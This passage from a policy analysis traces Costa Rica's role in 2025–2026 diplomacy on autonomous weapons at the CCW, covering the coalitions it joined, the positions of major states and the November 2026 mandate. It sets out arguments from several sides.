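In Geneva, Costa Rica joined a different coalition, made up of 39 CCW parties and three observers (Kiribati, Samoa and Thailand). Brazil read out a statement for these 42 states at the Group's September 2025 session. They considered the chair's rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and were ready to negotiate within the CCW, according to Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025).

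The range of signatories was more striking than their number. Sixteen NATO members signed, including France and Germany, as did Pakistan, a nuclear-armed state. The United Kingdom did not sign, as Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* reports. Germany and Italy had stopped sponsoring the resolutions in New York after 2023 but were willing to join a call for negotiations as long as these took place in Geneva.

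To be part of this group, Costa Rica again accepted weaker language than its own. The statement does not call for a legally binding instrument. It praises the two-tier structure of the rolling text but refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control" where Costa Rica would say "meaningful human control". But Costa Rica gained a commitment from major European military powers to begin negotiating on a particular text, which no resolution had given it.

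Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland then turned the statement into a working paper for the annual CCW meeting in November. The published version, CCW (2025), lists Costa Rica among 44 supporters. Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria had joined, while Malawi and Samoa were no longer listed. The paper had little chance to influence the meeting, which lasted 31 minutes, according to Varella's *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2025).

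Support for negotiations on the rolling text grew quickly in 2026. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by Stop Killer Robots' monitoring arm, Automated Decision Research, counted 46 supporting states at the end of 2025. Another 26 joined in March, helped by a statement from the African Group. At the GGE's final session, Brazil delivered an updated statement for 47 countries, which added four supporters, bringing the total to 76. Of these, 70 were CCW parties, a majority of the treaty's 128. Costa Rica counts towards the 76 because of the statement it signed in 2025, but whether it signed the 2026 update is unconfirmed.

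Some of the 76 have never explicitly asked for a binding treaty. Automated Decision Research counts 130 states that have expressed general support for one since its monitoring began. Costa Rica is among both the 76 and the 130.

| Grouping | Date | Demand | Costa Rica's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft Protocol VI | 2022–23 | A binding protocol to the CCW | Co-author |
| Belén Communiqué, more than 30 states | February 2023 | Urgent negotiation of a binding instrument, in no particular forum | Host and co-organiser |
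| Austria's resolutions, 28 to 43 sponsors | 2023–25 | First a report, then consultations, then completion of the elements | Original sponsor each time |
| Brazil's joint statement, 42 states | September 2025 | Negotiation of "an instrument" within the CCW | Signatory |
| Working paper, 44 states | November 2025 | The same | Signatory |
| Brazil's updated statement, 47 states | September 2026 | The same | Unconfirmed |

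In 2023 Costa Rica used its own conference to take the discussion of autonomous weapons beyond the CCW. By late 2025 it was signing texts that sent the discussion back there. Circumstances had changed in Geneva, where there was little to support in 2023, but by 2025 there was a two-tier draft and a mandate about to expire.

### How active is Costa Rica?

Costa Rica's record is weaker in negotiating drafts line by line, which takes much more work than signing a statement. At the Group's session in March 2026, Automated Decision Research recorded 49 countries speaking for themselves or for a group. The 26 most active spoke at least five times each, and they included Brazil, Colombia, Cuba, Mexico and Panama but not Costa Rica.

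The count is a better measure of who could shape the wording than of support for a treaty, because Russia spoke more than anyone else and eight of the 26 oppose a binding instrument. Costa Rica's small mission, which covers many subjects, may have had to leave much of the work on wording to Brazil and Mexico, although Panama, which is smaller than Costa Rica, spoke at least five times.

Costa Rica was also absent from two groups of states that pushed for negotiations before the Review Conference. The first group co-sponsored an event in New York on 23 September 2026, where ministers and UN officials met to call for treaty talks to begin in November. Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the six co-sponsors as Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and the Philippines. All but Nigeria had been original sponsors of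 L.41 alongside Costa Rica. The second group was the seven states that proposed negotiations ahead of the conference.

Some evidence points the other way, though most of it is older. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2024) shows that Costa Rica spoke in its own name at the annual CCW meeting in November 2024, and it spoke in five of the six thematic sessions in New York the following May. UN General Assembly's *Report of the First Committee* (2025) lists a Costa Rican diplomat, Ana Maricela Ávila Becerril, as the committee's rapporteur in the autumn of 2025, the officer who presents its reports to the Assembly. Like Chan Valverde's term as chair, this shows that Costa Rica takes disarmament seriously, but a rapporteur does not promote national policy. Costa Rica's most recent national statement on autonomous weapons, Pizarro Campos's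 speech of April 2026, set a standard for human control that was, if anything, stricter than before.

Costa Rica therefore seems to have been less prominent in 2026 than in 2023, while its government was changing its foreign minister and both of its UN ambassadors. This does not necessarily mean that it retreated from its demand for a treaty. Halfway through the Review Conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the parties left the question of legal force open at the end of the conference. No Costa Rican statement repeating or softening the country's demand has come to light from that week.

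## The opposing positions and the points of dispute

Most of the states that resisted a treaty in 2026 accept that people should keep some control over autonomous weapons. They disagree with Costa Rica about whether this requires new law and who decides how much control is enough. In September, the week after the Group finished its report, they explained their positions to the Review Conference's preparatory committee. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is a machine-generated transcript of that debate, and it records some speakers, including Russia's, through an English interpreter.

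### The United States and Russia

The United States has opposed a treaty under presidents of both parties. The State Department told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time to begin negotiating a legally binding instrument". According to the magazine, Washington feared that a treaty would hamper legitimate and even life-saving technology in the countries that obeyed it. In its 2024 submission to the Secretary-General, the United States argued that humanitarian law already applies to the use of any weapon. It also pointed to its non-binding declaration of ten measures for all military uses of AI.

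The United States made its case more fully in a working paper of 4 November 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. The United States argued that states can revise a non-binding document as technology and military practice change, and can apply it without waiting for ratifications. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armies use them properly, and that nobody has shown that new legal limits are necessary.

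The point about speed would be more persuasive if the United States had proposed to move quickly. It wanted a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next Review Conference in 2031. The seven states that wanted a protocol proposed to have a draft ready in 2027.

Russia told the preparatory committee that it saw no "convincing arguments" for preventive restrictions on the weapons, which it said had "big advantages" and could reduce harm in war. It called human control important for complying with the law, but said the forms and methods of control "should be left up to states to decide". It wanted the Group to remain "a forum for discussions" and called work in any other forum counterproductive. Russia and the United States share a legal position but differ on the Group's task, since the United States was willing to write a non-binding instrument.

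### India, Israel and Türkiye

India argued that states "inhabit different security realities". It has disputed borders with two nuclear-armed neighbours, so giving up a type of weapon could be far riskier for India than for Costa Rica. India also wanted to protect research and civilian technology from stigma. It asked for a mandate that gave states enough time to keep deliberating and to compare how they apply the agreed principles at home. India voted against the General Assembly's first resolution in 2023, but it was not among the five states that opposed the 2026 one in committee.

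Israel, one of the five, said much less. It stressed that the Group's report did not prejudge the nature of whatever followed, and offered to continue "constructive discussion" in the CCW.

Türkiye made the most precise legal objection, on the last day of the Group's session. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate rejected the idea that the Group's work should lead to a binding instrument or lay the groundwork for one. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that codifies many of the rules on targeting and requires states to review new weapons. It worried that a text full of "must" would apply those rules to states that had never accepted them. The United States, India and Israel are also outside that treaty, so a protocol that merely restated "existing law" could create new obligations for all four states.

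### France, Germany and Britain

France and Germany would start negotiating now and settle the legal form later. Both countries, like Costa Rica, joined the *Working paper* (2025) by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland, which called for negotiations on an instrument without specifying that it should be legally binding. In September 2026 France said that the next mandate "could be a mandate for negotiations", but added that France would accept whatever could win consensus. It also listed technical gaps for experts to fill, such as limits on how far a system may change its own mission parameters. Germany looked forward to "discussing the next mandate" and to deeper work on "a meaningful instrument", which is vaguer than the working paper's call for negotiations.

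Britain's position in 2026 was more cautious than this group's, though diplomats and campaigners sometimes count it as a member. It had not signed the joint statement, and in September it asked for a mandate that could "command broad support" without calling for negotiations. It also wanted the process to keep drawing on legal, military and technical expertise.

Norway took a middle position. It wanted a negotiating mandate that allowed for prohibitions, regulations and practical guidelines together, with a binding instrument as one aim. Such a mandate would let states that oppose a treaty help write the rules without first agreeing to be bound by them.

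### What the Group agreed in September

The Group adopted its report on 4 September. That day, Le Poidevin of Reuters reported that three diplomats doubted it would, because of opposition from the United States and Russia.

The report's working description of the weapons depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. Before the adoption, the Group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained that a weapon falls outside the description if officers pick out a particular enemy formation and send the weapon against it, but inside if they specify only a class of targets, such as air-defence radars, and the system chooses among them. The loitering munition that hunts for radars would therefore count.

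According to 日本時事新聞, the agreed elements also call for a responsible human chain of command and rule out transferring responsibility to a machine. They call for appropriate limits on an operation's scale, duration, area and target types. Armies should be able to stop or disable a weapon where feasible, and should guard against biased data and operators trusting the machine too much.

Treaty supporters made large concessions to reach this agreement. Austria complained that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes "at last minute". Ireland said the text had lost its references to predictability, reliability and traceability, the role of ethics, and legal reviews of weapons after modification. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reports that Belgium warned before the session against a "consensus spree" of deletions. *Road to nowhere* (Acheson, 2022) describes a precedent in 2022,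 when the Group started from a draft that most delegations supported and ended with a "hollowed out" report.

The deletions removed wording close to Costa Rica's 2024 request for a ban on autonomous weapons whose functions people cannot predict, explain or track. Even so, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the report a sufficient foundation for negotiations, and most of the disappointed governments agreed.

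### Is existing law enough?

The general rules of the law of war do not specify how long a commander may let a radar-hunting munition search, or over how large an area. If each state decides for itself, as Russia proposes, one army might allow ten minutes and another a day, and both would claim to obey the same law. Austria warned the preparatory committee that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine international law.

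The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) made a related criticism of the September report. After the final session, its delegate told the preparatory committee that the report restated general rules without turning them into guidance for people who build and use the weapons. In August, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had praised the draft elements for capturing much of the Group's discussions.

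The United States partly agrees. It told the committee that the Group needed more time to work out how existing rules apply and when states should review modified systems. Existing law therefore leaves important questions open, but the answers need not be binding, since a manual or a declaration could supply the same details. Costa Rica's claim that weapons without human judgment "cannot comply" with the law would settle the matter if it held, but it is hard to defend for a munition that attacks warships where there are no civilian vessels. Its allies' argument that the law is uncertain is more modest and easier to defend.

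### What should a treaty prohibit?

The Red Cross wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. Its delegate said the ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support throughout the Group's work, although it was left out of the report.

The law already forbids weapons whose effects an army cannot limit, so a sceptic could call the first ban redundant. Brazil's complaint that the final text of the September report "fell short of recognizing" this prohibition is a good reply. If the rule is already law, its opponents should lose little by restating it, and their reluctance suggests that they either doubt the rule or fear how others would apply it to software.

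A ban on targeting people with autonomous weapons would change the law much more. Soldiers may lawfully attack enemy soldiers, so the ban would forbid some attacks that are legal today. A state that expects to defend a long front with few troops therefore has a reason to refuse it. The main arguments for the ban are human dignity and the difficulty of recognising surrender. Costa Rica's draft protocol does not include such a ban, so on this question it is closer to the military powers' position than the Red Cross's proposal is.

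Even the treaty's supporters disagreed about whether the September report kept the two-tier structure of prohibitions and regulations. France and Spain said it did, but Cuba listed that structure among the things the Group had removed.

### Must states settle the legal form first?

Singapore gave the best argument for waiting. It called a binding instrument the "gold standard" but said a premature one would not meet that standard, because it would hardly work without the states that have the most advanced weapons. Leaving the instrument's form open also helped the Group agree on a text in September, which it could hardly have done if agreement had implied a treaty.

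Türkiye's statement shows the drawback of this method. A government that suspects a text may one day become binding will examine every "must" as if it already were. States can then end up with a declaration that is worded as cautiously as a treaty but is not legally binding.

Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and Panama wanted the Review Conference to end the uncertainty by ordering negotiations, which Brazil, Ireland and Panama said should be on a new protocol. They argued that negotiators could resolve the remaining disagreements during the talks. The Red Cross delegate said that the old mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done" and that the only sensible next step was to write the instrument.

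### The November mandate

Russia blocked the agenda at the start of the Review Conference on Monday 16 November in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. By Friday evening, negotiators had run past their deadline and were considering a non-binding deal, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

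The parties finished on Saturday morning. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and the parties instead told the Group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The table compares this outcome with the old mandate and the main proposals, using figures from 日本時事新聞.

| | What the Group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
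|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate of 2023 | Elements of an instrument, nature open | 2026 | 10 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference paper | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| **Adopted mandate** | An instrument, nature open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

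日本時事新聞 reports that the Group will also study how existing law applies, which measures would help states carry it out, and whether humanitarian law needs codifying and developing. The Group will then recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. Its 2027 sessions will run from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September. The report relies on the version of the final document that the UN posted as adopted. The parties made oral changes when they adopted it, so the official edition may differ in detail.

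The Group has made progress by moving from listing the contents of an instrument to writing one. Russia wanted a forum for discussion but got a drafting body. The United States got the ten days a year it wanted, but with a deadline well before 2031. Costa Rica's side did not get negotiations or a promise that the result will be binding. In practice, "elaborating" a text by consensus may be much like negotiating it, and Russia probably cared about the word "negotiating" because it implies an intention to conclude a treaty.

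The Associated Press (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" while admitting that it could be viewed less favorably. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, an advocacy group, called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

### One objector or 163 votes

The First Committee's October resolution, which called on the CCW parties to move to negotiations, passed by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. Abstentions do not count toward the majority, so 85 votes in favour would have been enough.

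In Geneva, a single party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) can block a decision that the other 127 support. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States cast the five opposing votes in New York. All except North Korea belong to the CCW, so any one of the other four could have blocked a negotiating mandate in Geneva, although together they made up about 2 per cent of the counted vote in New York.

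Defenders of consensus reply that these numbers are the wrong measure, because a treaty without the states that build the weapons would mostly restrain countries that were not going to build them. South Korea wanted "all major states" in the process, and Japan called for rules that can "command consensus". Many supporters of a treaty also prefer to keep the talks in the CCW in Geneva. South Africa demanded a negotiating mandate and in the same speech warned against moving the talks elsewhere. Brazil called the CCW the best path but said that the goal "cannot be indefinitely postponed".

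In 1995 the CCW parties agreed by consensus to ban blinding lasers before any army had used them, and 111 states had joined the resulting protocol by May 2026. Costa Rica has cited this precedent. But autonomous weapons are already in service, and several large armies expect to depend on them, so a ban would require states to give up much more.

Panama raised Article 8 of the CCW as an intermediate possibility. It allows a majority of the parties, 65 of 128, to require a conference on a new protocol, and by August 2026 Stop Killer Robots had counted 66 parties that were ready to negotiate. Article 8 would be less useful at the end of the process, because the conference must adopt a protocol the same way states adopted the convention, by consensus.

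### The nuclear ban as a test

The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is the best test of negotiating by majority vote. In December 2016 the General Assembly voted 113 to 35 to open negotiations, which a Costa Rican diplomat, Elayne Whyte Gómez, chaired. The conference met for about four weeks in 2017 and adopted the treaty by 122 votes to 1, with the Netherlands voting against and Singapore abstaining. The treaty entered into force in January 2021.

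None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in negotiating the treaty, and none has joined it. On the day it was adopted, the United States, Britain and France said they did not intend ever to join. Supporters hope the treaty will gradually make nuclear weapons less acceptable, but it has not obliged any state to dismantle a warhead. The majority route therefore produced a treaty quickly but did not bind the states whose weapons prompted it.

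A treaty on autonomous weapons could do somewhat better than the nuclear ban treaty. Thirty-five states, including most of NATO, opposed starting the nuclear negotiations, while only five voted against the 2026 call for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Autonomous weapons are also much cheaper than nuclear ones, and dozens of countries could build or buy them, so a treaty among those countries would restrain real programmes. This matters to Costa Rica, which worries about weapons reaching criminal gangs in its region. However, the October vote was for negotiations in the CCW, and states such as France and Germany might not take part if the talks moved to New York. A treaty made there would almost certainly begin without Russia, the United States and Israel.

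### Does having no army help?

Costa Rica has no autonomous weapons programme, so critics can't easily accuse it of seeking a military advantage. Its diplomats have also won positions of trust, with Whyte Gómez presiding over the nuclear talks and Maritza Chan Valverde over the First Committee. Nearly every government in Latin America and the Caribbean accepted its invitation to the Belén conference. These successes don't prove that Costa Rica's influence comes from having no army, because Austria, Brazil and Mexico have armies and have led much of the diplomacy on autonomous weapons.

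The evidence that Costa Rica lacks leverage is strongest in Geneva. It cannot offer to give up a weapon in exchange for a concession, and its signature on a treaty would not change any arsenal. Its veto is formally equal to Russia's but much less useful, because blocking a decision preserves the status quo that Costa Rica wants to change. The American proposal for subgroups on legal and technical questions would also favour delegations that can send several specialists at once. Costa Rica does not appear among the speakers in the preparatory committee's debate on autonomous weapons in September.

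Panama, which also has no army, criticised the gaps in the Group's report, asked for a protocol, and proposed cutting the Group's meetings to five days a year if the parties only renewed the old mandate. Two months later it was one of the seven states that proposed negotiations. Panama did not get what it wanted, but its example suggests that Costa Rica's low profile in 2026 was due more to staffing and political priorities than to the abolition of its army.
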